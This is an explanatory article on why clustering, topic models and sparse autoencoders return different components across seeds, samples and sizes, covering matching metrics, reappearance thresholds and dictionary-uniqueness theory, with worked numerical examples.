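# Instability of discovered latent structure across random seeds, samples and model sizes

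## What topic models, clustering and sparse autoencoders extract, and what can vary

Unsupervised learning is machine learning that looks for structure in unlabelled data. A clustering algorithm divides points into groups. A topic model extracts lists of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents, which readers usually recognise as themes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the internal activity of a neural network as a sum of a few simpler patterns, drawn from a long learned list. These groups, themes and patterns are the components that the methods extract. There is usually no answer key to check them against, and a second run of the same program often returns a somewhat different set.

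### k-means and the local optimum

Blömer, Lammersen and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of the k-Means Algorithm*, say k-means is probably the most widely used clustering algorithm of all time. The user supplies a set of points and a number k. The goal is to place k centres so that the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. The output is the k centres, which also partition the data by assigning each point to its nearest centre.

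Finding the best placement of the centres is intractable in general, so people use a heuristic that Lloyd proposed in 1957. It starts from k centres, often data points picked at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between points and their centres, so the procedure always stops, but not necessarily at the best placement.

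K-means can divide four points on a line, at 0, 2, 5 and 6, into three clusters in different ways depending on where its centres start. If they start at 0, 2 and 5, the point at 6 joins the centre at 5, that centre moves to 5.5, and the algorithm stops with {0}, {2} and {5, 6}. The squared distances from the points to their centres add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the centres start at 0, 5 and 6, the point at 2 joins the centre at 0, that centre moves to 1, and the algorithm stops with {0, 2}, {5} and {6}, where the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The algorithm stops there because every point is nearest to its own centre and every centre is the mean of its points. This second result is a local optimum, meaning that no small change available to the algorithm improves it, even though a better solution exists, here with a quarter of the sum.

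Blömer and colleagues use a similar arrangement of points to show that the bad partition can be arbitrarily worse than the good one. If the last two points are one unit apart and the first two are g units apart, the bad partition has g² times the squared error of the good one, and the algorithm can get stuck in it as long as the middle gap is wider than g. *K-Medoids for K-Means Seeding* (Newling and Fleuret, 2016) gives an example with only three points and two clusters in which two starts lead to different partitions.

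The usual workaround, according to *Clustering* (2022), is to run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result that scores best on the algorithm's objective, and many implementations do this by default. Choosing better starting points also helps. The k-means++ method picks the first centre at random and each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre, which tends to spread the centres out. On the four points above, choosing three starting points at random leads to the bad partition half the time, compared with about one time in five for k-means++.

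### Topic models

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known topic model, LDA. Its input is the number of times each word occurs in each document, ignoring word order. A topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A genetics topic, for example, gives high probability to "gene" and "dna" and very little to "opera".

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats each document as if a random process had generated it. The process first draws a mixture of topics from a Dirichlet distribution, say 60 per cent genetics, 30 per cent evolution and 10 per cent computing. For each word position, it then draws one topic from that mixture and one word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring from the words the topics and mixtures that probably produced them. The output is a word distribution for every topic and a topic mixture for every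 document. The user sets the number of topics beforehand.

Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. For an article on how few genes an organism needs to survive, the fitted mixture gave substantial weight to only a handful of topics. The most frequent words in those topics were recognisably about subjects such as genetics, evolution and computers. The algorithm had no information about these subjects, and people supplied the topic names.

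Inferring the topics exactly from the observed words would require summing over every possible assignment of words to topics, and the number of assignments is exponentially large, so analysts approximate. Sampling methods repeatedly reassign words to topics at random, in a way that makes probable assignments turn up more often. Blei notes that analysts often keep just one assignment from the end of the process. Variational methods replace the exact calculation with a simpler one and improve the fit step by step, much as k-means does. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (Mantyla, Claes and Farooq, 2018) attributes LDA's instability to the random draws of the sampling methods. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a variational method that makes no random draws after the start can still stop at a local optimum.

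Blei, Ng and Jordan encountered such optima at points where some or all of the components are identical. Identical components receive identical updates and never separate, so the topics have to start out different. Random values are the easiest way to make them differ, but the three authors instead started each topic from five documents.

Matrix factorization is another way to find topics. It takes a table of word counts, with a row for each document and a column for each word, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables. One holds the weight of each topic in each document, and the other holds the weight of each word in each topic. In non-negative matrix factorization, a common variant for text, all weights must be zero or more, and the objective is typically to minimize the squared difference between the original table and the product. The algorithm usually starts from random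 tables and alternately improves each one while holding the other fixed, so it too can stop at a local optimum.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE does something similar with the activity inside a neural network. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The individual numbers, one per neuron, are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), offered a possible explanation by showing in miniature networks that a layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature gets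 its own direction across many neurons and few features are active at once. An SAE is meant to find those directions.

It has two halves. An encoder turns the activations x into a list z, usually much longer than x and mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The columns together form the dictionary, and the number of columns is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. One feature in this Anthropic study responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the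 training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4.

With so many directions to choose from, countless combinations could rebuild the same activations, so training also has to force most of z to zero. The older method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

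loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against reconstruction error. The penalty shrinks strong activations as well as superfluous ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured this shrinkage by keeping the same features active and re-fitting only their strengths. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, and 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap disappeared.

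A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero, and minimises only reconstruction error. The same re-fitting did not change the average strength of its activations. But every token gets the same number of active features, however simple or complicated its context. Large SAEs also tend to accumulate dead features, which stop activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features were dead without countermeasures, and that 7 per cent were dead in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

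An SAE's weights, like topics, start from random values because two features with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences between their SAEs to the many local optima of this loss.

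### Seed, sample and size

Computers normally generate random numbers with a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. The seed fixes the starting centres, topics or weights, the later draws of a sampling method, and often the order of the training data. The same program, data and seed should return the same components, so changing only the seed shows how much of the result comes from chance in the fitting. Paulo and Belrose isolated the effect of the starting weights by training SAEs on exactly the same data in the same order and varying only those weights.

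The sample is the data set, such as a selection of documents from an archive or a stretch of text passed through a network. Even an algorithm that always found the best solution would return different components on different samples, because the best solution depends on the sample. For example, the best partition of the points 0, 2, 5 and 6 into three clusters is {0}, {2} and {5, 6}, but if the last point is 8 instead of 6, the best partition is {0, 2}, {5} and {8}.

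Model size can mean the number of components or the size of the network under study. The user has to choose the number of components and cannot do so just by minimizing the objective. The lowest achievable k-means error keeps falling as k rises, until every point is its own cluster, and a wider SAE reaches a low reconstruction error more easily. As for network size, Gao and colleagues held the number of active features constant and found that larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error. An SAE of a given width therefore probably leaves out more of a large network than of a small one.

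Published comparisons often change several of these factors at once. Bricken and colleagues trained two networks with different seeds, then trained SAEs on activations from different tokens in each. A feature that appears in both is stronger evidence of stability than one that persists when only the SAE's seed changes. If a feature appears in only one, the cause could be the network, the sample or the SAE's own training.

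### Repeating, replicating and recovering

Repeating a run means fitting the same data again, usually with a new seed. Replicating it means fitting new data from the same source. Recovering the truth means finding the structure that generated the data. Researchers do not always distinguish between these terms. Mantyla and colleagues define stability as a model's ability to "replicate its solutions", but all 20 of their runs used the same collection of about 270,000 notes written by programmers on changes to the Firefox browser.

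A clustering can repeat across runs and still be wrong. Suppose the points at 0, 2, 5 and 6 came from two sources, one centred near 1 and the other near 5.5. An analyst who asks for three clusters and keeps the result with the best objective value from a hundred random starts will get {0}, {2} and {5, 6} almost every time, which splits the first source in two. *Local Search k-means++ with Foresight* (2024) treats getting stuck in a local optimum as only one of two main reasons for a bad clustering. In that case, the best clusters under the objective may be what the user needs, but the algorithm misses them. More restarts help with this problem, but not with an unsuitable objective or number of clusters.

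For SAEs, a good score can be even weaker evidence of real structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure, because it would have a direction for every possible input.

### The hope for a complete list of features

How much this variation matters depends on what people use the components for. In a footnote, Blei, Ng and Jordan make "no epistemological claims" for their topics beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions over words. On that view, two runs that fit equally well but return different topics are just two summaries. Mantyla and colleagues warn, however, that a researcher who bases a conclusion on one unstable topic can still go wrong.

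Some interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, hoped for much more. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a network. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the kind of claim they had in mind. Ordinary testing measures average behaviour on chosen inputs, whereas this claim concerns the worst case on inputs nobody has tried. With a complete list of features, researchers might instead check that the network has no mechanism for lying. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

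Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of features that a sparse autoencoder would return if its dictionary could be arbitrarily large. They took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description. Elhage and colleagues had earlier considered three working definitions of a feature. They leaned towards a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network would *reliably* devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues also relied on recurrence across networks. They took the reappearance of features in a second network as a sign that the features are not artefacts of the extraction method, or at least that the method produces them consistently.

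Paulo and Belrose argue that the hope for a full list of features seems to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that an SAE of any width delivers such a "canonical" list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 per cent of their features. This is direct evidence against the second presupposition but weaker evidence against the first, since a single true list could exist while each run finds a different part of it.

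## How components from different runs are matched and scored

Each run lists its components in an arbitrary order, so topic 3 in one run may correspond to topic 17 in the next. Paulo and Belrose point out that reordering the rows of a trained SAE's encoder, and the columns of its decoder to match, leaves its function and features unchanged. Comparing the weights entry by entry would still make the two SAEs look very different. To compare runs, researchers therefore need either a measure that does not depend on order or a rule for matching components between runs.

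### Clusters: counting pairs of points

For clusterings, the usual measures avoid the problem by comparing pairs of points. Haslbeck and Wulff (2016), in *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability*, check whether two clusterings treat each pair alike, either by putting both points in one cluster or by keeping them apart. The share of pairs treated alike is the Rand index. The two k-means results on the points 0, 2, 5 and 6 were {0}, {2}, {5, 6} and {0, 2}, {5}, {6}. They agree on four of the six pairs, which gives a seemingly respectable Rand index of 0.67. However, all four are pairs that both clusterings keep apart, and no pair is in the same cluster in both results.

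The adjusted Rand index corrects for this kind of cheap agreement. Let N be the number of pairs, P the number that the first clustering puts together, Q the number that the second puts together, and T the number that both put together. If points landed in clusters at random, with the cluster sizes fixed, T would be PQ/N on average. The index is

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

The index equals 1 for identical clusterings and is about 0 for chance agreement. In the example, T is 0, P and Q are 1 and N is 6, so the index is −0.2, slightly worse than chance.

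Correcting for chance matters most when there are many clusters, because any clustering then puts nearly all pairs of points in different clusters. Haslbeck and Wulff clustered resampled versions of 150 points from three groups. The uncorrected disagreement had a local minimum at three clusters, the correct number, but fell below that minimum from about 23 to 25 clusters onwards. They fixed this by dividing the disagreement by the amount expected if points were randomly allocated to clusters of the same sizes. For a single pair of clusterings, one minus that ratio is the adjusted Rand index.

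### Topics: overlap of the top words

Readers usually see only the most probable words of each topic. Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017), in *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, compare these lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words in both lists divided by the number of words in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

One study ran LDA repeatedly on *New York Times* articles and listed the top ten words of the sport topic from five runs. The lists from the first two runs share nine words, which gives a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82. The first and fourth lists share only "game", "team", "season", "play" and "games", which gives 5/15, or 0.33, even though half the words in each list match. The index doesn't account for the order of the words within each list.

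To score a whole model, Belford and colleagues pair each topic in one run with a different topic in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total Jaccard index, and report the average over the pairs. They also tried a simpler measure that pools the top words of all topics in each run and compares the two pools, but it misses words that move between topics. Suppose one run returns {game, team, season} and {bank, market, shares}, and another returns {game, team, market} and {bank, season, shares}. The pools are identical, but the average Jaccard index of the best pairing is only 0.5.

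The measured difference also depends on the length of the word lists. On the same newspaper articles, the average difference between the word pools of two LDA runs, where 0 means no difference, was 0.47 with ten words per topic and 0.23 with a hundred. Because a topic model also links documents to topics, Belford and colleagues also assign each document to its strongest topic and compare the resulting partitions as one would compare clusterings.

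### SAE features: cosine similarity and two ways of matching

For SAE features, the standard measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on their lengths, which is useful because an SAE could double the length of a direction and halve the feature's activations without changing the reconstruction. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But the best match among many thousands of random directions has a higher similarity, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score of random dictionaries.

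Given the similarity of every feature in one dictionary to every feature in the other, there are two common ways to pair them. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its most similar counterpart, even if another feature already has the same one. Optimal matching allows each counterpart only once and maximises the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this optimum without trying every possible matching. The two methods can disagree, as in this made-up example with three features in each SAE:

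| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The average similarity is 0.87, and all three pairs exceed 0.7. Optimal matching can use B1 only once. Pairing B1 with A1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 2.00. Pairing it with A2 instead leaves A1 with B2 and raises the total to 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.75 = 2.25, the highest of the six possible totals. The average is then 0.75, and only two pairs exceed 0.7. A1 counts as unmatched although B1 is almost identical to it, because the algorithm maximises total similarity. The result of nearest-neighbour matching depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from B, only two of the three features have a counterpart above 0.7, since the closest match for B2 is A1 at 0.60.

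Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, score two dictionaries by the average over the optimal matching. This is the mean correlation coefficient, which they take from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals:

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum runs over the pairs in a one-to-one matching, the maximum is over all such matchings, and n is the size of the smaller dictionary. Taking the absolute value makes opposite directions count as a perfect match. This suits independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. It is less clearly appropriate for SAEs, because their activations are never negative and two features with opposite directions therefore change the reconstruction in opposite directions.

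Optimal matching is slow. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features, and Song and colleagues needed a few hours to compare two dictionaries with 65,536 features. For real SAEs, the choice between optimal and nearest-neighbour matching seems to matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of features matched by the two methods. Paulo and Belrose also got essentially the same share of matched features with either method, because most features' optimal partner was also their nearest neighbour. The methods disagree in the made-up table because two features in one SAE have the same nearest neighbour in the other, which is apparently uncommon in real SAEs.

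### The 0.7 threshold and the reappearance rate

Researchers cannot tell from an average how many features recur. To count them, they need a cut-off, often a cosine of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues take this value from Leask and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose use it too, but with a stricter rule. They match the SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

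Two features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.7 can still differ a good deal. At the threshold, the angle between them is about 46 degrees, and just over half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other direction.

Some evidence supports a cut-off in this region. Paulo and Belrose found two peaks in the distribution of similarities, one for close counterparts and one for largely unrelated pairs, so a cut-off between the peaks is natural. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper on feature consistency by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), a language model rated how similar the automatically written descriptions of matched features were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. Each average covered only 20 pairs, and the ranges are too wide to favour 0.7 over, say, 0.6 or 0.8.

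With more than two runs, researchers can score each feature separately. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one SAE as a reference and count how many of the others contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the one in question. The reappearance rate is

p = (number of other runs with a match) / (number of other runs)

A feature with matches in 57 of 95 other runs has a rate of 0.6. With three other runs, the rate can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so small experiments cannot distinguish a feature that nearly always recurs from one that usually does.

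Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average reappearance rate of features was about 0.75. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (52 per cent of features) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (10 per cent). One could therefore accurately summarise the same experiment as "three quarters of features recur", "half of features are stable" or "only a tenth are unstable".

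### Same direction, same activations or same effect

Decoder cosines leave out when a feature is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between directions. Activation similarity compares the activations h and k of two features over many inputs:

ρ = E[hk] / √(E[h²] E[k²])

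Here E is the average over inputs. The result is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Causal similarity applies the same kind of normalised product to the changes in the network's output caused by removing each feature's contribution from the network's activations.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction. Suppose first that the network's activations always lie along one direction g, with a strength z that varies between inputs. One feature represents z when it is at most 2, and another represents it when it is larger. Both features have direction g, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose that the activations are always z times the sum of two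 perpendicular directions. Two features with activation z, one for each direction, reconstruct this exactly. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

Causal similarity depends on activation similarity, decoder cosine and the rest of the network. If the path from the layer to the output acts as a fixed linear map, causal similarity equals activation similarity times the cosine between the two decoder directions after the map, so it cannot exceed activation similarity. The map can make perpendicular directions parallel. It can also remove what two nearly parallel directions share and leave only the parts that differ, which gives the two features opposite effects. A high decoder cosine therefore does not guarantee a similar effect, which is why *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass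 a test on the network's output.

### Optimal transport and split features

One-to-one matching works poorly when a feature in one SAE corresponds to several in another. Suppose one SAE has a single feature and a second SAE replaces it with four specialised features, each active on a different part of the original's inputs. If all five have the same decoder direction, every decoder cosine is 1, so nearest-neighbour matching finds a perfect counterpart for each of them, while one-to-one matching leaves three of the specialised features unmatched. If the four parts are equally large, each specialised feature has an activation similarity of only √¼ = 0.5 to the original. With a threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity, the original feature would seem to be missing from the second SAE.

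Suvorikova and colleagues handle such cases with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another while minimising the total of weight moved times dissimilarity. Each feature's weight is proportional to its average squared activation, and the weights in each SAE add up to 1. A transport plan divides the weight of every feature in the first SAE among the features in the second, so that each feature in the second receives exactly its own weight. The dissimilarity between two features is 2(1 − ρ), which is 0 if their activations are proportional and 2 if they are never active together. The minimised total measures how different the SAEs are, and the entries of the plan show where each feature's weight goes. In the example, a quarter of the original's weight goes to each of the four specialised features. In general, the fractions match the sizes of the parts if these features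 exchange weight only among themselves, but in a full dictionary other features can also exchange weight with them.

The fractions can also differ between two matched features, which a yes-or-no match would hide. Two SAEs trained on a very small language model each had a feature whose top words included "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75 per cent of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second feature's weight.

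The researchers applied the method to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, and two models trained on simple children's stories, TinyStories-1M and TinyStories-33M. They trained five SAEs for each combination of model and width, changing only the seed. On TinyStories-1M, the average cost between SAEs was 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about family. This difference is small but consistent. With 20 SAEs, all 190 pairs had a higher cost on the family stories. So the choice of comparison text can affect the score even when the SAEs stay the same. The difference was less consistent on the larger models. On GPT-2 at a width of 6,144, all ten pairs again had a higher cost on the family stories, but in tests with ten seeds at a width of 3,072, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero on all three larger models.

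Features that contribute little to the reconstruction account for a larger share of the disagreement between seeds than of the total weight. In the three larger models, the features that carried about half of the weight accounted for 16 to 29 per cent of the transport cost, while the weakest features, which carried only the last tenth of the weight, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent.

However, the total cost is hard to interpret on its own. The method adds a penalty that makes the plan unique and easier to compute, but also spreads each feature's weight over several counterparts. As a result, even an SAE compared with itself has a cost above zero, about 0.38 on TinyStories-1M at the main setting. With a weaker penalty, self-comparisons on GPT-2 kept 77 to 81 per cent of the weight on the identical feature, but those on Pythia kept less than 30 per cent. For Pythia, I would not rely much on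 how the plan matches any single feature.

 Its plans are too blurred for that.

### How these choices change the headline figure

Suvorikova and colleagues also scored the five TinyStories-1M SAEs with several simpler measures. On the family stories, the same SAEs received these scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average decoder cosine, optimal matching | 0.408 |
| Average decoder cosine, nearest neighbour | 0.435 |
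| Share of features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 1.1% |
| Average activation similarity, optimal matching | 0.570 |
| The same with average activations subtracted first | 0.476 |
| Share of features with an activation similarity of at least 0.7 | 28.7% |

The SAEs share almost none of their features under one measure and more than a quarter under another. The gap between measures may well be smaller in SAEs of realistic size, since these have only 64 features each. Still, a percentage of shared features means little unless the similarity measure is also given.

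The average similarity between matched features is also easy to confuse with the share of features that recur. Song and colleagues report a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that only 42 per cent of features were shared between two TopK SAEs on the same model. The SAEs differed in width, layer and training data, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in stability. But 0.80 is an average cosine, which could arise if every feature had a counterpart at 0.8, or if three quarters had a perfect counterpart and the rest had one at 0.2. Paulo and Belrose's matching rule also sets a condition on the encoder, which can only lower their figure.

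When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. It is therefore safer to compare SAE types within one study than to compare percentages from studies with different thresholds.

Rarely active features tend to have lower similarity scores. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the 127 rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. There were too few very rare features to change the overall score much. Based on the figures in their table, leaving out the 2,669 features that were active fewer than about 54 times per million tokens would raise the average by only 0.02. Their SAEs with an L1 penalty had many more features that were almost never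 active, and these lowered the average noticeably.

Dead features can lower the share of a dictionary that recurs across runs. If 2,000 of 10,000 features are dead and 6,000 of the others recur, the recurring features make up 60 per cent of the dictionary but 75 per cent of the features in use. Gao and colleagues observed 90 per cent dead features in an SAE trained without countermeasures. In such an SAE, at most about a tenth of the dictionary could recur except by chance. Weighting features by their activations, as the transport method does, removes dead features from the score.

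Shared starting weights can have the opposite effect. Two features that die early may match only because neither has moved far from their shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a related concern about an earlier study that successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They learned from the developers that all the SAEs in the collection used by the study had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

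## Theory: when the same data permit different components

Two runs on the same data can return different components because the optimiser reaches different local optima or because several solutions achieve the best possible value of the objective.

In the k-means example with points at 0, 2, 5 and 6, some runs got stuck at {0, 2}, {5}, {6} although {0}, {2}, {5, 6} was better. Restarts can help there. If the last point moves from 6 to 7, however, the two partitions tie for best, each with a total squared error of 2, and restarts can only show that there are two solutions.

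The two causes are harder to tell apart for SAEs, because two runs almost never reach exactly the same loss and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a real network's activations.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an SAE that gets stuck. The data contain two concepts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together. The SAE has two features and may use one at a time. Suppose the first feature responds to both concepts with strength 1 and has the decoder direction (½, ½), while the second is dead. The SAE then reconstructs both concepts as (½, ½), for a total squared error of 1, although two separate features would reduce the error to zero. Changing the decoder alone doesn't help, because (½, ½) is already the average of the two concepts. Small changes to the encoder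 alone don't help either, and training does not update the dead feature. Training can therefore end with one feature that mixes two unrelated concepts.

Tang and colleagues also found that different sets of features can fit the same data about equally well. On synthetic data with known directions, an SAE reached almost zero loss with features that matched none of those directions.

### One plane, many bases

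Ties are easiest to see in matrix factorization. Let each column of a table X be a data point. A factorization writes X as WH, where the columns of W are the components' directions and each column of H lists how strongly one data point uses them. In an SAE, W is the decoder and H holds the activations. Now take any square table Q that has an inverse Q⁻¹. Multiplying by Q and then by Q⁻¹ changes nothing, so

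X = WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

The columns of WQ are a different list of components. With strengths Q⁻¹H, they reproduce the data just as well as the original list, so we cannot use reconstruction error to choose between them.

Take the data points (3, 1) and (4, 2). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), their strengths are 3 and 1 for the first point and 4 and 2 for the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) work just as well:

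(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

(4, 2) = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

Both pairs of directions span the same plane, as does any other pair in that plane that isn't parallel. The cosine between (1, 1) and (0, 1) is 0.71, as is the cosine between (1, −1) and (1, 0), so the usual threshold of 0.7 would narrowly count these two bases as the same components.

Some choices of Q only reorder the components or change their scale. Hillar and Sommer (2011) point out in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that no method can remove this ambiguity. A "unique" dictionary is therefore one that is unique up to order and scale.

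Requiring non-negative strengths rules out some alternatives, but neither of the two bases above, because all the strengths are positive in both. A third data point at (1, 3) would rule out the second basis, where its strengths are 2 and −1. Non-negative matrix factorization also requires non-negative directions, so a few examples that each contain only one component can be enough to determine the directions. If one document lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), two non-negative components can reproduce both only if they point along the axes. Such examples are not enough for an SAE, because its decoder directions can have negative entries. For example, the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reproduce (1, 0) with strengths ⅔ and ⅓.

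Sparsity removes this ambiguity. Allowing only one component per data point rules out the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2), since (1, 0) needs both. But sparsity doesn't help when two components always occur together, because every data point then needs two components, whichever basis of their plane the method picks.

### When sparsity leaves only one dictionary

Hillar and Sommer proved that sparsity can determine a dictionary even when it contains more directions than the data have dimensions. Song and colleagues adapt the result to SAEs. It has four conditions:

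- Every data point uses at most k features.
- Both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, which says that no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same data point.
- Both dictionaries reproduce the data with zero error.
- The data include a sufficiently large and varied set of points.

If all four hold, the two dictionaries are identical up to order and scale.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent directions, and the condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3, because any two of them are linearly independent but the three together are dependent. The condition therefore holds for k = 1 but fails for k = 2, where the point (1, 1) can be written as either the third direction or the sum of the first two.

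The proof is short for k = 1. It starts with one pure data point for each true direction. In the other dictionary, each of these points must be a multiple of a single direction. Two points can't share a direction there, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. So each true direction has exactly one partner, which points the same or the opposite way.

For larger k, all points that use the same k features lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Given enough such points, any other dictionary that fits them must also devote k features to that subspace. The intersections of these subspaces then determine the individual directions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows how few combinations of features this can require. For example, 16 features can be arranged in a four-by-four grid,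 with each data point using the features of one row or one column. These eight combinations are enough, out of 1,820 possible sets of four, because each feature is the only one that its row and column share.

Garfinkle and Hillar also extend the result to dictionaries with some reconstruction error or too many directions. If the reconstruction error is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. If the dictionary is too wide, the theorem can still guarantee that it contains some of the true directions. In the grid example, a dictionary with 19 directions instead of 16 must contain at least 13 of the true ones, up to noise. With 32 directions, the theorem no longer guarantees any. Song and colleagues describe a related problem in wide dictionaries, which they call selection ambiguity. Several learned features can match one true feature almost equally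 well, and different runs select different ones.

### Which conditions real SAEs meet

A TopK SAE satisfies the first condition by design. The spark condition is probably not the main obstacle either. Garfinkle and Hillar note that almost every dictionary satisfies it if the data have at least 2k dimensions, although checking whether a particular large dictionary does is computationally intractable in general.

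Zero error is much harder. Song and colleagues link it to having an encoder that can recover any code with at most k active features from the activations it decodes to. Such an encoder guarantees the spark condition, because if two such codes produced the same activations, it would have to return both. They argue that TopK training pushes SAEs towards this solution.

But a standard encoder can't complete the round trip for a wide dictionary if k is 2 or more. It calculates each feature's strength from a single weighted sum of the network's activations. For that sum to be right whatever the strength of another feature, the weights must give zero for the other feature's direction. If this holds for every pair, no direction can be a combination of the others. A layer with 768 neurons can have at most 768 such directions, whereas SAEs usually have thousands. At best, training can make the round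 trip approximately correct for the codes that actually occur.

The data condition, as stated, is also far out of reach. The version that Song and colleagues use requires k times the square of the number of possible k-feature combinations. For an SAE with 4,096 features and k = 40, the required number of data points has 195 digits. This many points are sufficient but not always necessary. In a small synthetic test with 16 features and k = 3, the formula requires 940,800 points, but Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs came close to the true dictionary with 50,000.

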